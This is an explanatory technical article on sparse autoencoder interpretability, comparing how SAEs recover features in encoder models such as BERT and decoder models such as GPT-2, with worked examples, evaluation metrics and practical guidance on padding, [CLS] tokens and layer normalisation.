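# Sparse-feature interpretability in encoder and decoder language models

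## Encoder models, decoder models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a kind of legal phrase. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, took up the method in earnest in 2023 and have applied it mostly to models that generate text from left to right. Another family of language models fills gaps in text using the context on both sides. This family includes BERT, the protein model ESM-2 and many of the models behind search and classification systems. There is less evidence about how well SAEs work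 on these models and whether they yield the same kinds of features.

### Two kinds of transformer

Both families are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words; in a protein model, single amino acids) and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position's vector on its own. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) writes the layer in two steps:

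X′ = LayerNorm(X + Attention(X))

Y = LayerNorm(X′ + FeedForward(X′))

X holds one vector per position, and LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size. Because of the plus signs, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it, so every position carries a running sum from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running sum is the residual stream, a central idea for Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most SAEs take their training data from it. (BERT normalises after the addition, as above. GPT-2 and most later models normalise the input to each part instead, which leaves the sum itself alone.)

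Leaving aside some linear transformations, attention outputs a weighted average of its input vectors, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, where the network computes the weights from the vectors themselves. A mask determines which weights are set to zero. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the model T5, distinguishes a fully visible mask, which leaves all weights free, from a causal mask, which sets wᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i. In a five-token sentence, the third token's vector can draw on all five tokens under a fully visible mask, but only on the first three under a causal mask, however many layers the model has.

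An encoder model uses the fully visible attention mask and usually learns by masked language modelling. *BERT* (2018) selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a special mask token and a few with random words, and trains the model to predict the originals. For example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]". A decoder model, such as GPT-2, Llama or Qwen, uses the causal mask and learns to predict the next token at every position. T5 has both an encoder, which processes the input with full visibility, and a causal decoder, which generates the output while also attending to the encoder's output.

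Two more encoder models come up often in this literature. ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), accepts up to 8,192 tokens and alternates between global and local attention. In its local layers, each position can attend only to a window around itself, in both directions, so not every layer attends to the whole input, although the model as a whole does. ESM-2, which Lin, Akin and colleagues presented in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*, applies masked prediction to protein sequences and comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

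Engineers can change the mask after training. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) does this with Google's Gemma, a decoder model, and compares causal with bidirectional attention during fine-tuning. But changing the mask does not remove the effects of the original training. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built Ettin, a suite of paired encoder and decoder models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share data, shape and recipe, and differ only in attention and training objective. The researchers then trained each finished model on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, a 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a 1-billion-parameter model converted from a decoder.

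Encoder models are also still widely used. Weller and colleagues count 90 million downloads of the base version of BERT in March 2025, and new encoders keep appearing, such as the Icelandic models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026).

### Why single neurons mislead

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. In this approach, researchers pick one coordinate of an activation, collect the inputs that increase it, and look for what those inputs share. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

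The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

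Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. This interference does little harm when features rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of it. Superposition works much better in high-dimensional spaces, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

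A second reason to distrust single coordinates applies in the residual stream. Rotating all the vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the model's outputs unchanged but make its coordinates completely different. There is therefore little reason to expect any particular coordinate to have a meaning.

Neither argument depends on the attention mask, so both should apply to BERT as much as to GPT-2. But Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to any real network.

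### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If superposition holds, an activation is a sum of a few unknown directions, and the task is to find them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set it up in exactly these terms and pointed out that it matches a known problem, sparse dictionary learning. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with simpler letters:

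z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the SAE encoder. It takes an activation x, subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a bias c, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The entries of z are called latents, and z has many more entries than x. The second line is the SAE decoder. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the latents' values. Together the columns form the dictionary.

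The loss has two terms, the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and the L1 penalty ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of all latent values. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Doubling a column of D and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so training can reduce the loss without making the latents sparser. Implementers commonly prevent this by fixing the length of every column at 1.

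Gao and colleagues instead adopted TopK, which drops the penalty. The SAE encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

For example, suppose the activation is x = (0.2, 3.6, 0.1) and the dictionary has four directions of length 1, one more than the number of dimensions in the space. Suppose also that the offsets are zero and that E contains the same directions as D. The SAE encoder then takes the dot product of x with each direction.

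| Latent | Direction | Product with x | Value after TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.2, 3.6, 0). It differs from x by 0.1 in the third coordinate, so the squared error is 0.01. The coordinates of x alone would badly mislead a reader. The second coordinate, 3.6, is the sum of contributions of 2.4 and 1.2 from two latents. The first is close to zero although both latents affect it strongly, because their contributions of 1.8 and −1.6 nearly cancel.

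The L1 penalty makes the values of active latents too small, a problem called shrinkage. In the same example, with λ = 0.2 and latents 3 and 4 at zero, the values 3.0 and 2.0 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.01. Lowering both values by 0.1 raises the error to 0.03 but reduces the penalty to 0.96, for a total of 0.99. Training therefore lowers the values, although this makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. Several SAE variants exist mainly to avoid shrinkage. Gated SAEs determine whether a latent is active separately from estimating its size. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged.

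TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for a comma as for a dense technical term. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint by pooling the latents of a batch of B activations and keeping the kB largest, so some activations receive more than k and some fewer (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooled selection. Matryoshka SAEs instead change the dictionary, nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and training each to reconstruct the activation.

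Another problem with large SAEs is that many latents can die, meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. With a better initialisation and an extra loss term that reactivates dead latents, 7% of its latents were dead.

### How researchers measure the result

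Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. L0 is the average number of active latents per activation; in the example above it is 2. Researchers report both because it is easy to improve one by making the other worse. Good values for both don't guarantee a useful SAE. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but nobody would learn anything from it.

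Splicing tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures how much the model's loss rises. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight standard evaluations, express the result as loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

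H is the model's normal loss, H* the loss after splicing, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means no damage. The score makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the same SAE spliced in predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, which is much more informative. H here is next-token loss; for an encoder model, researchers have to use the loss on masked tokens instead.

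Automated interpretability scores are used to test whether a latent has a describable meaning. One language model receives text samples on which the latent is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict the latent's behaviour on new samples. Cunningham and colleagues scored the correlation between predicted and actual values, while Karvonen and colleagues scored how accurately the model picks out the activating samples. Of the first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small decoder model, one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero. Later work has raised doubts about how much such scores prove.

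Ablation and steering test how a latent affects the model's output. To ablate a latent, the researcher sets it to zero and observes how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active on apostrophes, the main result was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". To steer the model, the researcher sets a latent to a chosen value, or adds a multiple of its direction to the activation, in the hope of pushing the output towards a concept.

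With both kinds of edit, if the researcher feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model, the measured effect includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. Changing only the latent's own contribution to x avoids this. In the worked example, ablating latent 2 this way means subtracting 2 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0) from x, which gives (1.8, 2.4, 0.1) and keeps the 0.1 in the third coordinate that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

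### What it means to recover a feature

Nobody has a list of the features that GPT-2 or BERT contains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this lack of ground truth a critical challenge for the field. In practice, "the SAE recovered this feature" always means that a dictionary trained at a given layer, on vectors from given positions, isolates the feature according to a given test.

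Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents had higher interpretability scores than older decomposition methods, but that this advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 independent component analysis scored as well, and in the final layer the SAE offered almost no improvement. They suspected that the scoring method might be partly responsible, since later features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output. Results also depend on which vectors the SAE is trained on. A dictionary trained on single-token vectors decomposes a different object from one trained on pooled embeddings, which each represent a whole text, even when both kinds of vector come from the same model.

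Whether a latent counts as having recovered a concept can depend on the test. Karvonen and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" is active on 95% of the right tokens but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, where a more specific latent activates instead. A classifier built on the first latent alone would do well, and a researcher could fairly report the feature as recovered. However, zeroing that latent would remove only part of the information, so a test that requires the concept to disappear would count it as a failure.

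A failed search for a feature is also hard to interpret. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, list four possible causes: the representation the researcher chose, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data, and the SAE encoder's own errors. They cite an artificial experiment with 128 planted features, in which a TopK SAE found 98.4% of the features with k set to 20 but 23.4% of the same features with k set to 50. So if an SAE finds a feature in a decoder model but misses it in an encoder model, the difference is evidence about the two models only if the researchers also matched the dictionaries, the data and the sparsity.

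### A literature built on decoder models

Such matched comparisons are scarce because most of the work has been on decoder models. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies published up to 12 October 2026. It classifies them by dictionary design, by what researchers do with the features, and by language task, but does not tally the models they study. The models in its detailed comparisons are nearly all decoder models, mostly from the Gemma and Llama families. It mentions text encoder models only in passing. One study removes traces of language identity from the pooled embeddings of multilingual-e5-large, an encoder model for retrieval, so that a query can match documents in other languages. Another trains SAEs for text classification on both encoder and decoder models.

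Neuronpedia, the public platform where researchers share and browse SAE latents, is even more one-sided. In 2026, all 40 models it lists are decoder models, from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M to recent releases of Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. It does not include BERT, T5 or ESM-2. Karvonen and colleagues likewise trained their suite of more than 200 SAEs on two decoder models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

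These counts are evidence of where researchers have put their effort, but only weak evidence of where the method works. The imbalance probably follows the wider field. Weller and colleagues observe that the field focuses almost exclusively on decoder models because they generate text more easily. Researchers applied sparse coding to BERT as early as 2021, before most of the SAE literature existed. The imbalance has still affected the tools, however. Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from five-sixths of the way through the network, late enough to contain many features but early enough to avoid specialisation for next-token prediction. That reasoning does not directly apply to BERT, which never predicts a next token, so anyone who trains an SAE on it has to choose the layer on other grounds.

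## What attention direction and training objective predict

BERT differs from GPT-2 in which tokens a position can draw on and what the model has to predict there. Both differences should affect the dictionary an SAE learns, and some of the effects can be predicted before training one. One result follows with certainty from the attention mask, while the training objective supports only expectations, some of which researchers have tested by other methods.

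### What an activation can depend on

Let t₁, …, tₙ be the tokens of a text and hᵢ the vector at position i in some layer. The causal mask limits hᵢ to the first i tokens however high the layer, because each layer mixes only vectors that are limited in the same way:

decoder model: hᵢ = f(t₁, …, tᵢ)

encoder model: hᵢ = gᵢ(t₁, …, tₙ)

An SAE computes its latents from hᵢ alone. If two texts have the same first i tokens, a decoder model produces the same hᵢ for both, so each latent has the same value at token i in both texts. A wider dictionary or more training data cannot change this.

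In a decoder model, the activation at "bank" is identical at every layer in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed" (assuming one token per word), so no dictionary can separate the riverbank from the financial institution there. The activations first differ at "steep" and "closed". In an encoder model, the activations at "bank" can differ after a single layer because attention can bring in the last word, but the model still has to learn to do this.

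The limit can be easy to miss in ordinary text because earlier words often settle the sense, as in "She paid the cheque into the bank", and the financial sense is common anyway. An SAE on a decoder model could therefore have a latent for financial institutions that is active at "bank" and whose description fits most samples. That latent would have exactly the same value at "bank" in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed". The problem is visible only in pairs like this, where the sentences are identical up to and including the ambiguous word.

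Published test sentences do not always allow for the fact that a decoder's vector for a word cannot reflect later words. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how far apart three decoder models place two senses of a word. In some of their sentences the clue comes before the ambiguous word, as in "grizzly bear". But in "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank". If the vector at "bank" differs from the one in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the word "river" cannot be the cause. They also swapped activations between matched sentences such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical up to "for", so swapping the vectors at "bank" would have no effect. Scott and colleagues included a control for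 word order, but it does not address clues that come after the ambiguous word.

A decoder model has less context to draw on than an encoder model, especially near the start of a text. In a text of n tokens, its positions draw on an average of (n + 1)/2 tokens. For a 512-token text, that is 256.5 tokens, compared with 512 in an encoder model. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that a decoder model's lower score on separating word senses does not by itself show weaker sensitivity to context. Their sampling probably adds to the problem because it keeps only a word's first occurrence in each Wikipedia introduction, which will often be near the beginning.

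The causal mask also gives researchers a control that encoder models lack. The vector just before a word is computed without access to that word, so it shows what context alone contributes. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses this to estimate how much of a word-specific pattern in decoder models' activations could have carried over from earlier words. The main estimates range from 8% to 21%, although the share reached 44% in the shallower layers of one model family. The same calculation would fail on BERT, where the vector before a word may include information from the word itself.

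### Later tokens and repeated input

Attention direction limits where a feature can be recovered, but it doesn't determine whether the model has the feature. In a decoder model, as in an encoder model, the vector at the last token can depend on the whole text. A dictionary can recover the sense of "bank" from that vector only if the model has computed the sense and kept it. Next-token training somewhat favors this, because the sense helps to predict what follows. For example, after "The bank was steep", a mention of mud is more likely than a mention of a loan.

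A fairer test of this uses a later token that both sentences share, such as "so" in "The bank was steep, so" and "The bank was closed, so", with many different clue words for each sense. The vectors at "steep" and "closed" themselves differ simply because the words differ, so almost any dictionary would separate them.

Another option is to give the model the text twice, so that every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (2024) tried this with Llama 2, a decoder model, on Word-in-Context, a benchmark for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The two uses count as having the same meaning if the similarity between the word's two vectors exceeds a threshold. Random guessing scores 50%, and people score 80%.

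| Model and input | All words (%) | Nouns (%) | Verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, text once | 62.9 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2, text twice | 68.4 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| BERT-large, text once | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Repetition closed about two-thirds of the overall gap between Llama 2 and BERT-large, including nearly all of the gap for nouns and a third of the gap for verbs. Much of Llama 2's deficit therefore seems to have come from missing context. The rest is hard to interpret because the two models also differ greatly in size and training data.

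*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test on another decoder model, Mistral-7B. The test used sentences with the same first half and different second halves. One ending paraphrased the ending of a reference sentence, and another meant something different. In a single pass, the vectors for the first half are identical because the model processes those words without access to the ending. When the model read each sentence twice, the average vector for the first half of the second copy was usually closer to the reference if the ending was a paraphrase, so information about the ending must have reached the earlier words.

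A researcher could train an SAE on second copies only, but would then be studying a slightly different question. A model can predict most of a repeated text by copying, and some latents would probably reflect that.

### What each objective rewards

BERT's masking procedure selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. It replaces 80% of these with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used the same procedure in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. In a 512-token text, leaving aside BERT's special tokens, it selects about 77 tokens on average, of which it masks about 61, replaces about 8 with random tokens, and leaves about 8 unchanged.

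| Treatment | Tokens | Prediction counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, replaced with the mask token | 61.4 | Yes |
| Selected, replaced with a random token | 7.7 | Yes |
| Selected, left unchanged | 7.7 | Yes |
| Not selected | 435.2 | No |

BERT's training loss is computed on about 77 predictions in a 512-token text. A decoder model's loss uses 511 predictions from the same text, one for every token after the first. The loss shapes BERT's vectors at the roughly 435 other positions only because the model uses them as context for its 77 predictions.

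The two groups of 7.7 matter more than their size suggests. Nothing distinguishes a selected but visible token from an unselected one, so the model needs a good prediction at every visible position. And when the loss does count such a prediction, the visible token is a random replacement half the time. The best strategy is to check how well the word fits. Suppose the context gives the visible word probability p, and the random tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of V tokens. The chance that the word is genuine is then

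p / (p + 1/V)

With a vocabulary size of V = 30,000, a word with probability p = 1/1,000 in its context is 97% likely to be genuine, while a word with p = 1/300,000 is only 9% likely to be. Masked training therefore rewards a feature that detects words that don't fit their context. Next-token training rewards such a feature less because it adds no errors to the text, although real text does contain typos.

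The two training objectives also favor different features at ordinary words. In "She opened the book and read the first chapter", a decoder model at "the" needs features that help predict the next word, such as "a noun comes next" or "something that can be opened". It has only "She opened the" to go on, so "door" would fit as well as "book". An encoder model predicting a hidden "book" can also use the word "chapter", so a feature for things people read becomes useful. Grammar and topic help with both tasks, so the two dictionaries should still overlap a good deal.

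Decoder and encoder models also make their predictions one position apart. A decoder predicts "book" from the vector at "the", while an encoder restores a masked "book" from the vector at its own position. When Weller and colleagues trained their finished decoder models to fill in masks, they predicted each hidden token from the vector before the mask, which kept the task close to next-token prediction. Because of this offset, comparing the two models' latents position by position could miss a feature that both models have.

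### Token identity from layer to layer

Voita and colleagues tested the effect of the objective directly in 2019, before researchers applied SAEs to language models. They trained six-layer transformers on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same data, shape and starting weights. For translation, they studied the encoder, which processes the source sentence. To measure how much information each layer's vectors carry about the token at their position, they sorted the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token.

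In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer. In the translation model it also fell, but much less. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues got almost the same curves with a second method, in which they checked, for 100 words, whether a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word or from similar ones, such as "was" and "were".

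The translation model, like the masked model, can attend in both directions, but its token information never recovers. Two-way attention alone is therefore not enough to produce the recovery, and the masked model's need to restore tokens is the natural explanation. When the researchers replaced tokens at random, the masked model's vectors gained information about the true token as they lost information about the false one, which supports this explanation. The next-token model gradually lost information about the previous word and gained information about the next.

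These were small models, and the masked one trained for a fixed million steps while the others trained until they converged. Later work partly supports these results. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) converts each layer's vectors into word predictions and counts how many are real words. For RoBERTa, an encoder model that improves on BERT's training, the curve is cup-shaped, with the middle layers producing word fragments and strings of punctuation. The curves for GPT-2 and Pythia are quite different. In the Word-in-Context test, BERT-large did best at layer 22, near the top, while Llama 2 did best at layer 12 of 32, or at layer 7 with repeated text. Scott and colleagues likewise found that decoder models separate word senses most in the middle layers, and that the vectors then partly converge again.

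Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report no recovery. They trained simple classifiers to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from each layer of 25 models. Accuracy fell with depth in every group of English models, most steeply in encoders. This doesn't directly contradict a recovery of token information, because a base form is not a token and the encoder curve averages two BERT models with DeBERTa V3, which is trained mainly to detect replaced tokens. Averaging could hide a recovery in BERT. Still, these results leave the drop in token information better established than its return.

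### Predictions for sparse dictionaries

Applied to SAEs, the argument gives five predictions that an experiment could contradict:

1. When two sentences differ only after an ambiguous word, an encoder model's latents at that word should separate the senses better than chance. (A decoder model's latents cannot, so a positive result there would mean a mistake in the experiment.)
2. A decoder model's latents should separate the same senses at later tokens that both sentences share.
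3. For features of a whole text, such as its topic, an encoder model's advantage should be largest at the first tokens and shrink towards the last.
4. In a model trained to restore tokens, the share of latents that respond to one particular token in any context should fall with depth and rise again near the top. In a decoder model it should keep falling, while latents that promote particular next tokens become more common.
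5. Dictionaries from encoder models trained with random replacements should contain latents for words that do not fit their context, and these should be rarer or weaker in decoder models.

The fourth prediction is the most likely to be wrong, given Li and Subramani's result. If the second failed, that would be the most interesting result, because it would suggest that decoder models use a word's sense without storing it in a form that a sparse dictionary can isolate.

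The method in *SharedSAE* (2026) could help test the first and third predictions. It trains one dictionary for several language models on stretches of text that match across their tokenizers. Each model has its own SAE encoder and SAE decoder, and its latents must also reconstruct the other models' activations. If an encoder model and a decoder model shared such a dictionary, the decoder model's latents at "bank" could not supply the word's sense when reconstructing the encoder model's activation. The resulting error should be larger near the start of a text than near the end. However, the training pushes every latent to mean the same thing in all models, so it could obscure features that only one model has.

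### Confounds

Most pairs of encoder and decoder models differ in much more than attention. The table lists the main differences and whether each one remains between the paired models in Weller and colleagues' Ettin suite.

| Difference | How it could affect a dictionary | Removed in an Ettin pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Changes which tokens a vector can depend on | No |
| Objective | Changes which features are useful, and how many predictions count | No |
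| Size | Changes how many features the model can learn and how much they overlap | Yes |
| Training data | Changes which features are worth learning | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Changes whether a word has one vector or several | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Adds, strengthens or weakens features after the original training | Yes |

In practice, encoder and decoder models also differ in size and training data, which makes the effect of attention direction hard to isolate. The largest encoder model in Li and Subramani's study has 418 million parameters and trained on roughly 32 billion tokens. The largest decoder models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and some trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. They found the steepest loss of word identity in encoder models, a more gradual loss in small decoder models and the least in large decoder models. This ranking roughly follows model size, so attention direction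 may have little to do with it.

Comparing one encoder model with one decoder model is not enough to show how the two families differ, even if the models are similar in size. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compared how easily researchers can read properties of word meaning from different layers. Decoder models tended to concentrate this information in the middle layers and encoder models tended to spread it more broadly, but the differences between individual models were larger than the difference between the families. Comparing the encoder and decoder of a single model does not isolate the cause of a difference either. *AdaptiveK* (2025) attributes a gap in SAE quality between the two halves of T5 to the difference between understanding and generating text, but the halves also differ in their attention masks and inputs.

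### What the Ettin suite makes possible

Ettin comes in six sizes, from 7 layers with vectors of 256 numbers to 28 layers with vectors of 1,792. The encoder and decoder in each pair were both trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues released the order of the training data and 236 checkpoints per model, so a researcher could compare when a feature first appears in the encoder and in the decoder.

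With data and size held equal, the encoder models did better than the decoder models on MNLI and chose gender-neutral pronouns more often in sentences about people's occupations. The pronoun results are not fully comparable, because the encoder models filled in a mask while the decoder models chose between complete sentences. They do suggest using SAEs to test whether latents for gender differ between models trained on the same text.

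Ettin's paired encoder and decoder models still differ in how many predictions they learned from. Weller and colleagues masked 30% of the encoder models' tokens for most of the training and 15% in the last phase, so an encoder model learned from about 0.6 trillion predictions and its paired decoder model from about 2 trillion. If an encoder model lacks a rare feature, the smaller number of predictions could be the reason. The encoder models also use sliding-window attention like ModernBERT's, according to *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026), so SAE features from a low layer may reflect less distant context than the formula for encoder models allows.

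As of December 2026, no SAE work on Ettin appears to have been published. A basic experiment would train SAEs of the same width and sparsity on the encoder and decoder of an Ettin pair, at the same layers and on the same text. This would show the joint effect of attention mask and training objective. Separating the two is harder, because a model that can see the whole input can predict the next token by copying it.

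The converted models can partly separate the effects of attention direction and training objective. Weller and colleagues retrained a decoder model to fill in masked tokens. It can draw on later tokens, but it learned most of its features from next-token prediction and still predicts each masked token from the position before it. If its latents separated the two senses at "bank", but token identity did not return in the top layers, that would support attributing the separation of senses to attention and the return of token identity to the objective.

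## Changing the decoder procedure to fit an encoder

A sparse autoencoder works on an encoder model without redesign. It takes one vector and returns a reconstruction, and its equations don't involve attention or token order. Researchers instead have to change which vectors they collect, where in the network and at what scale, and how they test the result on a model that doesn't predict a next token.

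Two recent projects studied text classifiers. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) analysed a BERT-base model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT whose layers share weights, to detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts.

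| Setting | Kerrigan and colleagues | Ghanadian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | ALBERT-base |
| Numbers per activation | 768 | 768 |
| Latents | 6,144 | 4,096 |
| Sparsity | TopK, k = 8 | L1 penalty |
| Padding positions | Kept | Removed |

Eight active latents per token is very few; Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing several sparsity levels with L0 between 20 and 200. One of the five doctoral students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool thought the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool, and the researchers suggest experimenting with size and sparsity. Comparable settings for RoBERTa and ModernBERT are harder to find.

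### Collecting activations

The first choice is whether to train the SAE on intact or masked text. About 12% of the tokens in BERT's training text are mask tokens, but a classifier or search system built on BERT processes intact text, so intact text is the natural choice for studying such a system. However, an SAE trained on intact text was never trained to reconstruct the vector at a mask token. If a researcher later splices it into the model at masked positions, some of the drop in the model's performance may come only from the unfamiliar input. Researchers studying how the model fills gaps should therefore include masked positions in the SAE's training data, or train separate SAEs for masked and visible positions, as *DLM-Scope* (2026) does for diffusion language models.

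Most decoder pipelines avoid the problem of padding. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which studies Llama 3.1 8B, joins its training passages and cuts them into chunks of equal length, so it needs no padding. Classifiers usually process each text separately and add padding tokens to the short ones. The attention mask keeps real tokens from attending to the padding, but the model still computes a vector at every padding position. For a 40-token article in a 128-token slot, 69% of the vectors come from padding. An SAE trained on all of them would use latents to represent padding, and its explained variance would be a poor measure of how well it reconstructs the article's vectors. Kerrigan and colleagues list ignoring padding as a future improvement, while Ghanadian and colleagues used the attention mask to remove the padding vectors. Joining texts works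 less well for an encoder model because each token could then attend to unrelated text on both sides.

BERT also adds a [CLS] token at the start of each input and a [SEP] token at the end. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), BERT's deeper layers give much of their attention to these two tokens whether or not they are relevant. Decoder models often have a similar token at the start of the text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* drops this token because it made training unstable. Dropping it from a decoder model loses no information about the text, because the first token attends only to itself and so has the same vector every time.

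[CLS] is different because it attends to the whole text, and in a classifier it usually carries the decision, so dropping it could remove the features a researcher is looking for. Leaving it in with the other tokens doesn't help much, since 1,000 articles of 100 tokens each contain only 1,000 [CLS] vectors among 100,000. A separate SAE for [CLS] is probably better for studying the decision, although it needs many more texts.

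The last step of collection is saving examples for people to read. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool shows the token with the highest activation and a few tokens around it. When a user copies such a snippet into the tool's test box, the latent's values may not match the original, because text outside the snippet also affects them. In a decoder model, only the text before the snippet can do this, but in an encoder model the text after it can too. Examples for an encoder therefore need enough context on both sides, as do the samples given to a language model for automated interpretability scoring.

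### Layer normalisation and the choice of site

BERT and ModernBERT place layer normalisation at different points. If F is either part of a layer (attention or feed-forward) and N is layer normalisation, the updates are:

BERT (post-norm): x′ = N(x + F(x))

ModernBERT and most decoder models (pre-norm): x′ = x + F(N(x))

N subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, s. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

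In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the sum itself. After L parts, the vector is exactly

x_L = x₀ + F₁(N(x₀)) + F₂(N(x₁)) + … + F_L(N(x_{L−1}))

so each part's contribution is still there at its original size. In a post-norm model, leaving aside the averages, gains and biases, the vector after two parts is

x₂ = (x₀ + F₁) / (s₁s₂) + F₂ / s₂

The first contribution has shrunk or grown twice and the second once. The values of s also depend on the text, so the same contribution can differ in size between sentences.

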